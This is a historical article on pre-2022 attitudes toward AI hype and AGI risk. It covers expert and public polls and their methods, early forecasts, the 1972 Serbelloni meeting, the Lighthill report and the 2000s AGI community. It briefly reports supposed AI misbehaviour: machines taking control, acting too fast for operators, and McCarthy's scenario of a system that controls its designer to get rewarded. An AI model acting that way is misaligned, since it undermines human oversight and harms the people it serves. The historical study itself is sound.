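# Public and researcher attitudes toward AI hype and AGI risk before ChatGPT

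## The terms of the debate and how opinions were measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do what people do by thinking. Its founders in the 1950s hoped to reproduce human intelligence as a whole, and people inside and outside the field have disagreed ever since about whether that would happen, how soon, and whether anyone should fear it. The disagreement produced many polls, press articles and public quarrels before 30 November 2022, when the company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that converses in ordinary language. Before then, many researchers distrusted claims that machines would soon match people, and many distrusted warnings about such machines. Much of the public was uneasy and expected the machines sooner than the experts did. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic developed amid these attitudes and presented themselves as responsible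 builders of the technology.

ChatGPT's release is a reasonable cutoff because researchers' forecasts shifted soon after it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports polls of authors from leading AI conferences, taken in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023. The date by which respondents gave human-level AI an even chance moved from 2060 to 2047 between the two polls, after moving by only one year in the previous six. ChatGPT may not explain the whole shift, since a stronger OpenAI model and two much-publicised open letters about AI risk appeared in the same interval. The 2023 poll also drew on six publication venues rather than two, although authors from the original two answered much like the rest. The cutoff also makes sense because by 2023 poll respondents could try a machine that could talk about anything, which most respondents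 in 2018 had to imagine.

### What the words mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do, rather than one narrow task. A program that only plays chess is narrow AI, even if it plays better than any human. The separate term became useful because "AI" had come to refer mostly to narrow systems. According to *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), researchers found the original goal far harder than they had expected and turned to solving one problem at a time, with the programmer supplying most of the ingenuity. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the first use of "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. They credit Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, with independently coining it in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* gives the year as 2002 and credits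 Legg, Goertzel and Peter Voss jointly.

AGI has no agreed definition. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects many, including OpenAI's, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, including long-term memory. A system that outperformed humans at most paid work but could not store new memories would meet only OpenAI's definition.

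Pollsters mostly used a different term, "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). Müller and Bostrom (2016) chose it for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, because they did not want to tie their questionnaire to any camp. They defined it as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical human. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, kept the term but used a stricter definition, under which unaided machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A 2018 poll of 2,000 Americans, reported in *High-level machine intelligence*, loosened this to doing almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. Other things being equal, a stricter definition should produce a later date, so the change from 2040 in the first survey to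 2061 in the second does not necessarily mean that researchers had become more doubtful.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. One proposed route to it is an intelligence explosion, in which people build a machine about as good as they are at designing machines, and each machine then designs a successor that is better at designing the next. In their surveys, Grace and colleagues put this idea in testable form by asking whether technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years once AI did nearly all research and development. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. These ideas often appear together, but a person can expect AGI and reject the intelligence explosion, or accept both and see no threat to human survival.

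AI hype means claims about what AI can do, or soon will do, that go beyond the evidence available when they are made. Whether a prediction was hype therefore depends on the evidence at the time, whether or not it later came true.

An AI winter is a period in which funding and interest in AI fall sharply after expectations are disappointed. The phrase goes back to a 1984 conference panel in Austin, Texas. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records the panel's discussion of a "deep unease" among experienced researchers that expectations had climbed too high and would end in disaster. Historians disagree on how many winters there have been. Many accounts place one in the 1970s, but Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that the research community grew steadily through that decade. The fear of a winter gave researchers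 a practical reason to dislike hype even when they shared the ambition behind it, because everyone in the field could lose their grants over a broken promise.

### Doubting the arrival, doubting the danger

The word "sceptic" is ambiguous in this debate because people use it both for someone who doubts that advanced AI is coming and for someone who doubts that it would be dangerous. One roboticist might think AGI is three centuries away but would probably be a catastrophe, while another expects it within twenty years and trusts engineers to keep it under control. A journalist could fairly call either of them a sceptic, even though they disagree about both when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it would be.

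Groups that agree on timing can still disagree about risk. Müller and Bostrom surveyed people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, along with the 100 most-cited authors in the field. The median dates for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence were almost the same, 2048 for the conference-goers and 2050 for the most-cited authors. But the conference-goers gave an existential catastrophe an average probability of 18%, compared with 8% among the most-cited authors. The size of that gap is uncertain because only 43 people in the first group and 29 in the second responded, but different views on timing are unlikely to explain it.

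Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, then asked how good or bad it would be. This separated doubts about whether HLMI would ever exist from doubts about its effects. Later surveys did the same, and readers of the results often forget this assumption. A respondent who gives HLMI a 50% chance of ever existing, and catastrophe a 10% chance if it does, believes the overall risk is 5% (0.5 × 0.1), but the survey records 10%.

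Warnings about AI can also be dismissed as hype. If the head of a company announces that its next system might escape human control, the warning sounds like an advertisement to a listener who doubts that such a system is coming, because only a very powerful product could be so dangerous. The executive may be sincere even if the listener is right about the evidence. Broadly similar suspicion was common among researchers. In the 2022 poll by Grace and colleagues, 59% attributed people's concerns about future AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of the research.

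### Ways of finding out what people think

Evidence about these attitudes comes mainly from four kinds of study. In polls of the public, pollsters question a sample chosen to resemble a country's population, including many people who have never considered the subject before. In polls of researchers, the organisers write to everyone on a list, often the authors at a conference, and count the replies they get. Expert panels are smaller and more selective, and their members may have time to study or debate a question. In studies of news coverage, analysts collect articles that mention AI from selected newspapers over a span of years and sort them by topic or tone. The totals show what editors printed, which is at best an indirect guide to what readers believed.

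Two polls on the same subject may not yield comparable numbers. In the 2018 American poll, each respondent chose one outcome of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), from extremely good to extremely bad. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, each researcher divided 100% among the same outcomes. A figure of 10% for an outcome would therefore be the share of people who chose it in the American poll, but how likely researchers thought it was in the other survey.

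### Who answers

The response rate is the share of people invited to a survey who answer it. A low rate raises concern about non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer hold different opinions from those who do not. For example, people who worry about AI, or who are tired of hearing about it, may be more willing to answer than people with neutral views.

Uneven response rates can also skew a survey's results. Müller and Bostrom received replies from 31% of the people they invited, but the rate ranged from 10% among members of the Greek AI association to 65% among people at two AGI conferences that the pair had organised or hosted. The AGI attendees were a fifth of those invited but more than two-fifths of those who answered. Their median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040, the same as for the whole survey, while the medians for the other three groups were 2048 or 2050.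 The much-quoted 2040 date therefore owes a good deal to the high response rate among AGI attendees.

Grace and colleagues had a response rate of 21% for their 2016 survey. Using public information, they compared 406 people who had responded with 399 who had not, and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. This is somewhat reassuring, but public records could not show whether the two groups differed in their opinions of AGI. Careful wording of the invitation helps a little with this problem. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe emails that gave the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50 for taking part. The same emails linked to the earlier surveys, so recipients could easily find out what kinds of questions to expect.

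### How the wording changes the answer

Question framing is the effect of wording on answers when the underlying question stays the same. In the 2016 survey, most respondents estimated when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answer gave a 50% chance within 45 years. A smaller group estimated when every *occupation* could be automated, and their combined answer was 122 years. An occupation is made of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues found gaps of more than sixty years in all three of their surveys and could not explain them. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that other writers reported the earlier figure, for tasks, far more widely than the one for occupations.

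Answers also depend on whether pollsters name a year and ask for a probability ("how likely is HLMI within 20 years?") or name a probability and ask for a year ("when will HLMI be 50% likely?"). A consistent person would reveal the same beliefs either way. In the 2023 survey, people given fixed years put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, while people given fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. Wording can have a much larger effect on estimates of small risks. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million between two ways of asking. The lower estimates came from those who had first seen the odds of other unlikely events.

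### Median and mean

The median is the middle answer once all the answers stand in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. They part company when a few answers lie far from the rest. Suppose ten researchers give these probabilities that AI will cause human extinction:

0%, 1%, 1%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 40%, 60%

The two middle answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The answers add up to 140, so the mean is 14%. If the most worried researcher's answer rose from 60% to 95%, the mean would rise to 17.5% and the median would not change. Unlike the median, the mean reflects how worried the most worried researchers are, but two of the ten people account for most of the total.

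In AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% and the mean was 14%. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (AI Impacts, 2023) warns against reading the median to mean that one researcher in twenty expected disaster. Nearly half of the respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

Forecast dates are skewed in a different way, because they can't be earlier than the survey but can be far in the future. Müller and Bostrom let respondents choose any year up to 5000. The median year by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving was 2040, and the mean was 2081. Both figures exclude the 4% who chose "never".

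### How separate answers become one date

Headlines such as "experts expect human-level AI by 2060" usually come from an aggregate forecast, a single probability curve made by averaging the curves fitted to each respondent's answers. Grace and colleagues took three points from each person, each pairing a year with a probability. They fitted a gamma curve, a rising curve whose shape depends on two adjustable numbers, to each person's points, choosing the one with the smallest total squared distance from the answers. They then averaged all the curves, year by year. Fitting curves also let them combine answers from people who were given years and asked for probabilities with answers from people who were given probabilities and asked for years.

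Three invented respondents, Anna, Ben and Carla, each give the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 50 years. Their answers fit the simplest gamma curve, in which the probability after *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*) and *h* is the number of years within which that person gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving. The value of *h* is 10 for Anna, 30 for Ben and 100 for Carla. The 28-year column comes from the fitted curves because the respondents weren't asked about that year.

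| | 10 years | 20 years | 28 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 75% | 86% | 97% |
| Ben | 21% | 37% | 48% | 69% |
| Carla | 7% | 13% | 18% | 29% |
| Average of the curves | 26% | 42% | 50% | 65% |

The average curve reaches 50% at about 28 years, so a survey taken in 2022 would report an even chance of HLMI by 2050, a date none of the three gave. Averaging their own even-chance dates would give 47 years. Averaging the curves limits the effect of one extreme answer. If Carla moved her date from 100 years to 1,000, the average of the dates would rise from 47 years to 347, but the aggregate forecast would rise only from 28 to 36.

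Adamczewski re-examined the method using the 2023 answers. Respondents never saw the curves fitted to their answers, and a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot always pass through three points. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski calculated that such misfits barely change the combined result. The choice between averaging the curves and taking the middle one at each year matters more. For Anna, Ben and Carla, the middle curve is always Ben's, which would make the headline figure 30 years. Adamczewski's firmest advice was to show the spread of opinion beside any single line. On a combined measure of tasks and occupations, the middle half of the 2023 respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere between 1% and 60%.

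## Early warnings, broken promises and the first polls, 1945 to 1990

### Electronic brains

When engineers at the University of Pennsylvania unveiled ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, in February 1946, American newspapers called it an electronic brain. Lord Mountbatten repeated the phrase in a speech in London that autumn, and the mathematician Douglas Hartree wrote to *The Times* to object that it misled the public about a machine that could not think for itself. Four years later *Time* put a computer in a naval cap on its cover and asked whether man could build a superman. Systematic counts of *New York Times* coverage start only in 1986, so estimates of public alarm in the 1940s are largely guesswork.

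Good (1962), a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, recalled that around 1950 most scientists denied that intelligent machinery was feasible. At symposia they liked to repeat that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do, except when it goes wrong.

In a 1951 talk, Turing said that once machines began to think they would soon outstrip people, and that at some stage we should expect them to take control. He gave no date for that, although in a 1950 paper he had predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting an argument. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in *Science* in 1960 that a machine pursuing a goal might act too fast for its operators to step in. He said they should therefore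 be sure beforehand that the goal they gave it was the one they really wanted.

Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had written a program that learned to play checkers, replied in the same journal that machines have no will of their own and only carry out their programmers' intentions. The Edinburgh researcher Donald Michie pointed out in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) that Samuel's program came to play far better than Samuel did, which helped to discredit the cruder versions of "you only get out what you put in". The program's skill did not show, however, that a machine could acquire aims of its own.

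Good went furthest, arguing in the mid-1960s that an "ultraintelligent machine", which he defined as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of the cleverest person, would set off an intelligence explosion. People would then need to invent nothing more, he wrote, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He acknowledged that the human race might become redundant, but most of his paper was about how such a machine might work.

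### Forecasts and what became of them

Good also gave dates for his predictions, as did several founders of AI. Muehlhauser (2016), then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced many of the best-known forecasts to their original publications. The table lists the main ones. Herbert Simon was an economist and psychologist who helped write some of the first AI programs, and Marvin Minsky co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

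| Made | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1957, Simon | A computer will be world chess champion within 10 years | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, 30 years late |
| 1957, Simon | A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value within 10 years | Not by 1967 on most accounts, though no agreed test exists |
| 1960, Simon | Machines will be capable of any work a man can do within 20 years | Failed |
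| 1962, Good | An intelligence explosion, at a guess in 1978 | Failed |
| 1967, Minsky | The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" within a generation | Failed |
| 1970, Good | An ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take 10 years | Failed |

Chess mattered because many early researchers believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human thought. ACM SIGART's *SIGART Newsletter Number 36* (1972), the bulletin of the main American computing society's AI group, reported Good's belief that an ultraintelligent machine would follow within five years of a program able to beat the world champion. It rated the best chess program at the time at 1,500 points, against 2,824 for Bobby Fischer. Deep Blue later beat the world champion, but no ultraintelligent machine followed. The early forecasters had misjudged both what chess demands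 and how long it would take to build a program that could beat the champion.

Muehlhauser argues that later writers exaggerate some of this optimism. Simon's 1960 sentence comes from a passage predicting that people would keep many jobs, including rough manual work and face-to-face services, because their comparative advantage would lie there. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant anything like human-level AI. But people can keep a comparative advantage in some jobs even when machines do every job better. Simon's cautious forecast about jobs therefore doesn't make his failed prediction about what machines would be *capable* of doing any less bold.

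In 1970 *Life* magazine attributed a more notorious forecast to Minsky, quoting him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had hosted the reporter at the laboratory that built the robot Shakey, said that the article described demonstrations that never took place. The reporter also misspelt the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described Shakey as fit to roam the moon, although it could barely navigate a straight corridor. Minsky's denial is plausible, although his 1967 forecast shows that he was optimistic about AI.

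Other leading figures were more guarded. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that work on imitating the brain's nerve cells would probably produce nothing spectacular for a decade or two. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would do little thinking of military significance before 1980, and added that the wait might be as long as 500 years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, that the methods of the time would not lead to general intelligence. AI researchers mostly ignored Dreyfus or misdescribed his argument. Muehlhauser expected to side with the researchers, but found the report largely correct when he read it.

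### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

In June 1972 ten men met for five days at Villa Serbelloni, a Rockefeller Foundation conference centre on Lake Como, to discuss what machine intelligence might do to society. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from the foundation's archive and the papers of its organiser, Michie. The documents show leading members of the profession raising many of the same worries as Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, four years before his book. Historians had mostly portrayed Weizenbaum as the decade's lone dissenter in a complacent profession.

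Michie came from a university, as did Peter Landin of Queen Mary College, John Alan Robinson of Syracuse University, and Cordell Green and John McCarthy of Stanford. (Powell lists him at MIT, but McCarthy's letterhead that spring was Stanford's.) Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Peter Will at IBM and Takayasu Ito at Mitsubishi Electric. Michie had invited the tenth, Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, as a "lay assessor". Michie's wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, also came. Michie insisted that she was a full member, but the centre's director, William Olson, counted her among the wives, and Green's outline of the discussions omits her. Olson wrote afterwards that the group had "badly needed" social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

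Michie had justified the meeting to the foundation with a paper by Richard Gregory, a psychologist and former Edinburgh colleague. Gregory argued that the most important questions concerned the ethics of responsibility and that nobody could settle them by measuring outcomes, using a machine judge as his example. Gregory did not attend, and Michie instead handed out a questionnaire on the first day and again on the last. It asked how many years, from five to fifty, would pass before machines approached adult human intelligence, and whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over".

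Green's outline records the dangers that the group discussed:

- loss of freedom as people hand decisions to machines
- loss of control because nobody can understand complex systems
- automatic networks that run cities with no regard for human values
- "aids for political megalomaniacs"
- democratic tyranny through better techniques of detection, persuasion and coercion
- "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence"

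The participants also discussed remedies, such as state control of access to large databases and research on programs that could explain other programs. In his published account, Michie added auditing procedures for software. But the participants all signed a conclusion that called for no action. In it, they acknowledged that computers and automation were already having important social consequences, and stated that machine intelligence needed more time to develop "to any significant degree".

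The meeting's purpose had changed during nearly two years of planning. Michie first called it "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker", and in April 1971 he described its subject as possible threats to man, including unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's self-image. By June 1972 the title was "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research", and the group's terms of reference covered good applications as well as bad ones. The new title moved the emphasis from what researchers ought to do to the effects of their work, which could be good or far in the future.

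Powell connects the change with a threat to Michie's grants. Britain's Science Research Council had asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician, to review AI, and Michie expected the review to recommend moving money from work like his to practical applications. In February 1972 Michie wrote that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it". Michie was fighting for his department, so he had good reason to put benefits on the agenda. But the only evidence that this was his motive is the timing. Powell quotes no letter in which Michie gives this reason, and she says only that the report might have influenced him.

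### Whether it was too early

According to Powell, the participants were disingenuous when they claimed that 1972 was too early to speculate about the effects of their research. They forecast dates, listed dangers and predicted benefits for five days, and claimed ignorance only when the discussion might have led to limits on their work. Powell attributes this to fear for their funding and to their confident guesses about the future.

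McCarthy gave his reasons in a letter to Michie, sent from Stanford University on 21 April 1972, that outlined the position he would take. He thought it was probably possible to make programs more intelligent than humans in every way, but the fundamental discoveries were still missing and might take anywhere from five to five hundred years. He argued that policy could wait because once researchers understood intelligence well enough to build it, they would know far more about the consequences of different policies and could also ask the machine. He doubted that the conference would be useful and warned that "we may just waste each other's time".

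The letter is evidence against the charge of insincerity, at least in McCarthy's case. He speculated freely and thought only policy premature, which is a consistent position. Powell takes the phrase "too early to speculate" from a 2016 book by Margaret Boden, who wrote that McCarthy refused to attend, but Powell herself shows that he did. McCarthy's laboratory was also not at risk, because it relied on American money. The five-to-five-hundred-year range is further evidence against a common suspicion about the field's founders. The earliest version Muehlhauser could find dated from 1977, so McCarthy might have adopted it only after bolder hopes had failed, but he was already using it in 1972.

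McCarthy's argument for waiting does not cover a second route to AI that he described in the same letter, a system that improves itself without any human understanding the improvements. If its designer rewarded it by pressing a button, the machine might find it easier to get the button pressed by "controlling him than by catering to his whims". McCarthy dismissed the danger because existing efforts were too primitive. But researchers who took this route would not understand intelligence by the time they produced it, so waiting for that understanding would be no protection.

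The funding explanation fits Michie better, but he kept pursuing the subject. He asked for £4,000 to continue the study for two years, tried to arrange further conferences in 1974, 1975 and 1976, raised the topic at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977 and proposed a course for Edinburgh undergraduates. Balfour told him that few of the others were interested. Balfour, a banker with no research grant to lose, had also wondered whether the time was right. The group's conclusion was inconsistent with its own list of dangers. Powell concedes that only further research can show how belief and self-interest combined in each man, which is a weaker claim than "disingenuous".

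### The poll of 1972

Michie also put his questionnaire to 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, and published the results in *Nature* in February 1973. It is the earliest known survey of expert opinion on human-level AI, and Muehlhauser found no other until 2005. Of the respondents, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% only after more than 50. (The figures are rounded.)

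The second question concerned a "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Michie did not give exact numbers or report how many people skipped the question. Most respondents also thought that success in the field would enrich human intellectual and cultural life, so some of those who saw a substantial risk of takeover probably expected this benefit too.

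Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noted how unexcited these answers were. The median choice was 50 years, or 2022, longer than the 30 to 40 years typical of later surveys. Since the form seems to have offered only five options, someone who expected AI in 35 years may have rounded up to 50. Even so, the poll suggests that the public forecasts of the period were a poor guide to ordinary opinion. Grace compared the poll with a collection of published predictions, with only eleven others from before 1980. People with bold views are more likely to publish them, and a questionnaire also reaches people who would never have written an article on the subject.

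Little is known about the poll's methods. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* could not establish whether Michie had conducted it himself, though Powell's archival work partly removes that doubt. Nobody has reported how he chose the 67 respondents or how many others declined, so the percentages describe only those respondents and perhaps their circle.

Within months, *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) reported a larger study. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and see the group's earlier answers before revising their own. Experts can come to agree through the group's influence as well as through argument. The researchers made up a list of products that AI might yield and asked specialists when each would reach the prototype and commercial stages, and whether its effects would be desirable.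 Their dates are not comparable with Michie's, because he had asked about a single distant goal. The paper also reprinted what appears to be Michie's data, so a later collection of forecasts counted it twice.

Powell describes the mood of the Delphi paper as strongly optimistic, but its abstract opens by stating that machines are "still remote" from intelligence as complex as human thought. The two attitudes are compatible because a researcher could expect useful products soon and a thinking machine much later. By 1973 this was a common position.

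### The Lighthill report

Lighthill finished his survey in July 1972, a month after the Serbelloni meeting. Lighthill (1972) explained in *Artificial Intelligence* that the council's chairman had wanted a view from outside the field, and that he himself was describing how AI looked to a lay person after two months of reading the literature. The council published the survey in 1973 with comments by four specialists, including Michie.

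According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), Lighthill thought that factory automation had brought tangible gains and that computers had helped psychologists and neurologists. He dismissed most of the "pure" research between these two areas, which centred on building robots, arguing that if it were any good it would have produced more applications by then. One of his main technical objections was the combinatorial explosion. As a problem grows, a program that searches through possibilities soon has too many to search, so success with toy examples is weak evidence that it will solve larger problems. Michie himself called this explosion the AI worker's "natural enemy" and thought the remedy was to give programs more knowledge.

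In a televised debate, McCarthy attacked the standard Lighthill was applying by pointing out that scientists had studied turbulence, a problem in Lighthill's own field, fluid dynamics, for a century without fully understanding it. According to McCarthy, Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence too, and the BBC cut the exchange from the broadcast.

The review was also less independent than it looked. The Royal Society, following the historian Jon Agar, notes that the council had given Lighthill a fairly strong steer about the findings it expected. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) also traces Lighthill's criticisms to his career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems, so he probably needed little steering.

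The British government then ended support for AI research in all but two universities, according to one standard account, and Michie's work suffered badly. It is less clear whether there was a general AI winter. American defence funding for AI fell at about the same time, and the US government had already cancelled its machine-translation projects after a 1966 committee found no prospect of useful translation. But Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who later wrote a history of the field, called 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", which agrees with Haigh's finding that the research community kept growing. The damage was worst in Britain and in certain specialities. Researchers everywhere could still see that an eminent outsider had put a department's future in doubt after only two months of reading, and that the early promises had made his work easier.

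### Weizenbaum and his colleagues

Weizenbaum objected to AI on different grounds. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements back into questions, and he was disturbed that people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that people should not give computers certain tasks, such as a judge's or a therapist's, even if computers can do them. He called the leaders of the field the "artificial intelligentsia" and condemned them for failing to ask what their work did to humanity.

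Better results could in principle have answered Lighthill, who had doubted that the research would succeed, but no technical result could answer Weizenbaum. In his review, "An Unreasonable Book", McCarthy found Weizenbaum's book moralistic and incoherent. Michie accused Weizenbaum of "demagogy" and said he believed that reason, knowledge and technology were on balance forces for good. Yet Michie had included an earlier paper by Weizenbaum in the reading for Serbelloni, and both men worried about programs that nobody could understand. Powell observes that they differed mainly over whether the research programme deserved faith. After 1976, a researcher who shared Weizenbaum's worries risked sounding like an enemy of the field.

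### The boom in expert systems

By 1980 many researchers had turned from general intelligence to narrower programs that were easier to sell. Among these were expert systems, which apply a long list of if-then rules that engineers drew from a human specialist. The best-known early example, R1, checked and completed computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year "Fifth Generation" project to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain responded with their own programmes. By one estimate the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. INPUT's *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985), a report for business customers, has a section titled "AI Market Exploding".

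The hype in these years was more about profits than thinking machines. Muehlhauser knows of only three published individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, all extrapolated from the growth of computing power. Even so, many researchers were uneasy. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982 that the field had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" when money was scarce, and he feared that a fad would again end in disappointment.

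Speakers at the 1984 panel that gave the AI winter its name had similar memories. Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which, within five years, the American military programme had collapsed, Japan had abandoned its project, every start-up had failed and researchers were hurriedly renaming their work to keep their grants. Roger Schank, also of Yale, admitted that ten years earlier he had told a colleague he could solve certain problems within a decade. He had not solved them, and now thought that fifty years might not be enough. He worried less about the public than about large companies, which were staffing AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject. He thought these companies would blame the field when the groups failed. Others on the panel were calmer. Ron Ohlander, who worked for the Pentagon's research agency, expected a shake-out but thought government funding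 would continue, and John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon doubted that disappointed customers would stop paying for research.

The pessimists were closer to the truth about industry. Expert systems were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their rules did not cover. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose machines caught up. In July 1990 the *Wall Street Journal* reported slow growth and "Big Cutbacks" in the American AI industry, which a contributor to *Comments on Martin Lam's article* noted with some relish. Japan ended the Fifth Generation project in 1992 without the intelligent computers it had promised. McDermott's worst case did not fully come true, since R1 and similar systems had saved money and basic research continued.

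People who had worked through both disappointments distrusted large claims. Critics and journalists quoted the field's old forecasts against it for decades, and journalists sometimes quoted forecasts that nobody had made. Researchers who had become cautious about predicting dates easily became wary of warnings that machines might take control, too.

At the 1984 panel, the science journalist Mitchell Waldrop described meeting people who feared surveillance, unemployment and a general loss of control to computers. According to McDermott and colleagues, he advised the field to "get out in front of this Frankenstein issue" and take a position on it. Schank, who spoke next, replied that the general public's beliefs were not an issue. The association that hosted the panel did not convene one on the long-term future of AI until 2008–09.

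## Researchers dismiss talk of superintelligence, 2000 to 2013

In the early 2000s, most AI researchers worked on specific problems, such as recognising speech or detecting fraud, and few wrote about machines as intelligent as people. Those who did mostly worked outside the leading university departments. Ben Goertzel was a mathematician who ran small AI companies in the United States. Shane Legg had worked for Goertzel before starting a doctorate in Switzerland in 2003. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no university degree, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build a superintelligence, though its aim later became working out how to make one safe.

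### A name for an unfashionable goal

Around 2002 Goertzel and a colleague, Cassio Pennachin, were editing a book about machines with broad, human-level abilities. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he knew their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. It implied that other researchers' AI was not real. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's phrase, "strong AI", similarly implied that other AI was weak, and philosophers already used it for the claim that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg said he had meant it as the name of a field of study. People online soon applied the term to a kind of machine and began asking when such a machine would arrive, although Legg had never defined the term.

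Pennachin and Goertzel wrote in "Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence", the opening chapter of *Artificial General Intelligence*, that work on AGI had "a bit of a bad reputation", as if it were as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. They objected that physics rules out perpetual motion but not thinking machines. In the book's preface, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) repeated Minsky's complaint from 2000 that the field had only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains".

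Some of the distrust came from the broken promises of earlier decades. AGI's supporters also implied that most of the field was working on the wrong problem, and they associated with people many scientists found odd. Bruce Klein, who organised the first AGI workshop with Goertzel, cared mainly about human immortality. Goertzel had won him over to AGI by arguing that it could solve the biology of ageing. Kurzweil was predicting a "singularity", when machine intelligence would transform the world faster than people could follow, and promising longer lives as one benefit.

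Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he had taken his doctorate in mathematics partly because AI departments were interested in narrow problems. Until about 2002 he thought it hopeless to look for wider support. He and Klein made the 2006 workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, free to attend and paid for it themselves, mostly from Klein's savings. There he realised that many AI researchers were "secretly harboring AGI interests" and kept quiet to protect their reputations. He advised anyone founding a field to expect people they respected to call them foolish.

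By 2013 the workshop had grown into an annual conference, so Goertzel was describing a success, and he admitted that a main aim had been to attract money and collaborators to his own projects. He had also recruited the first speakers from a social network he called fairly small. His account is good evidence that some researchers hid an interest in AGI, but it does not show how many did.

A complaint from the time partly supports him. Marcus Hutter, Legg's doctoral supervisor, said in 2009 that the top conferences and journals favoured extensions of established techniques and had a "high entry barrier" for speculative work. *Forget AI, All The Cool Kids Work on AGI Now* (2009) gave this as the reason about 100 researchers had chosen that year's AGI conference over the main American AI conference, which had drawn 1,000 in 2008. Reviewers may have rejected speculative papers because the papers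 had no results. The mainstream was also partly open to AGI research. The association behind the larger conference let Goertzel advertise to its members, and in 2012 its magazine published a joint paper on AGI.

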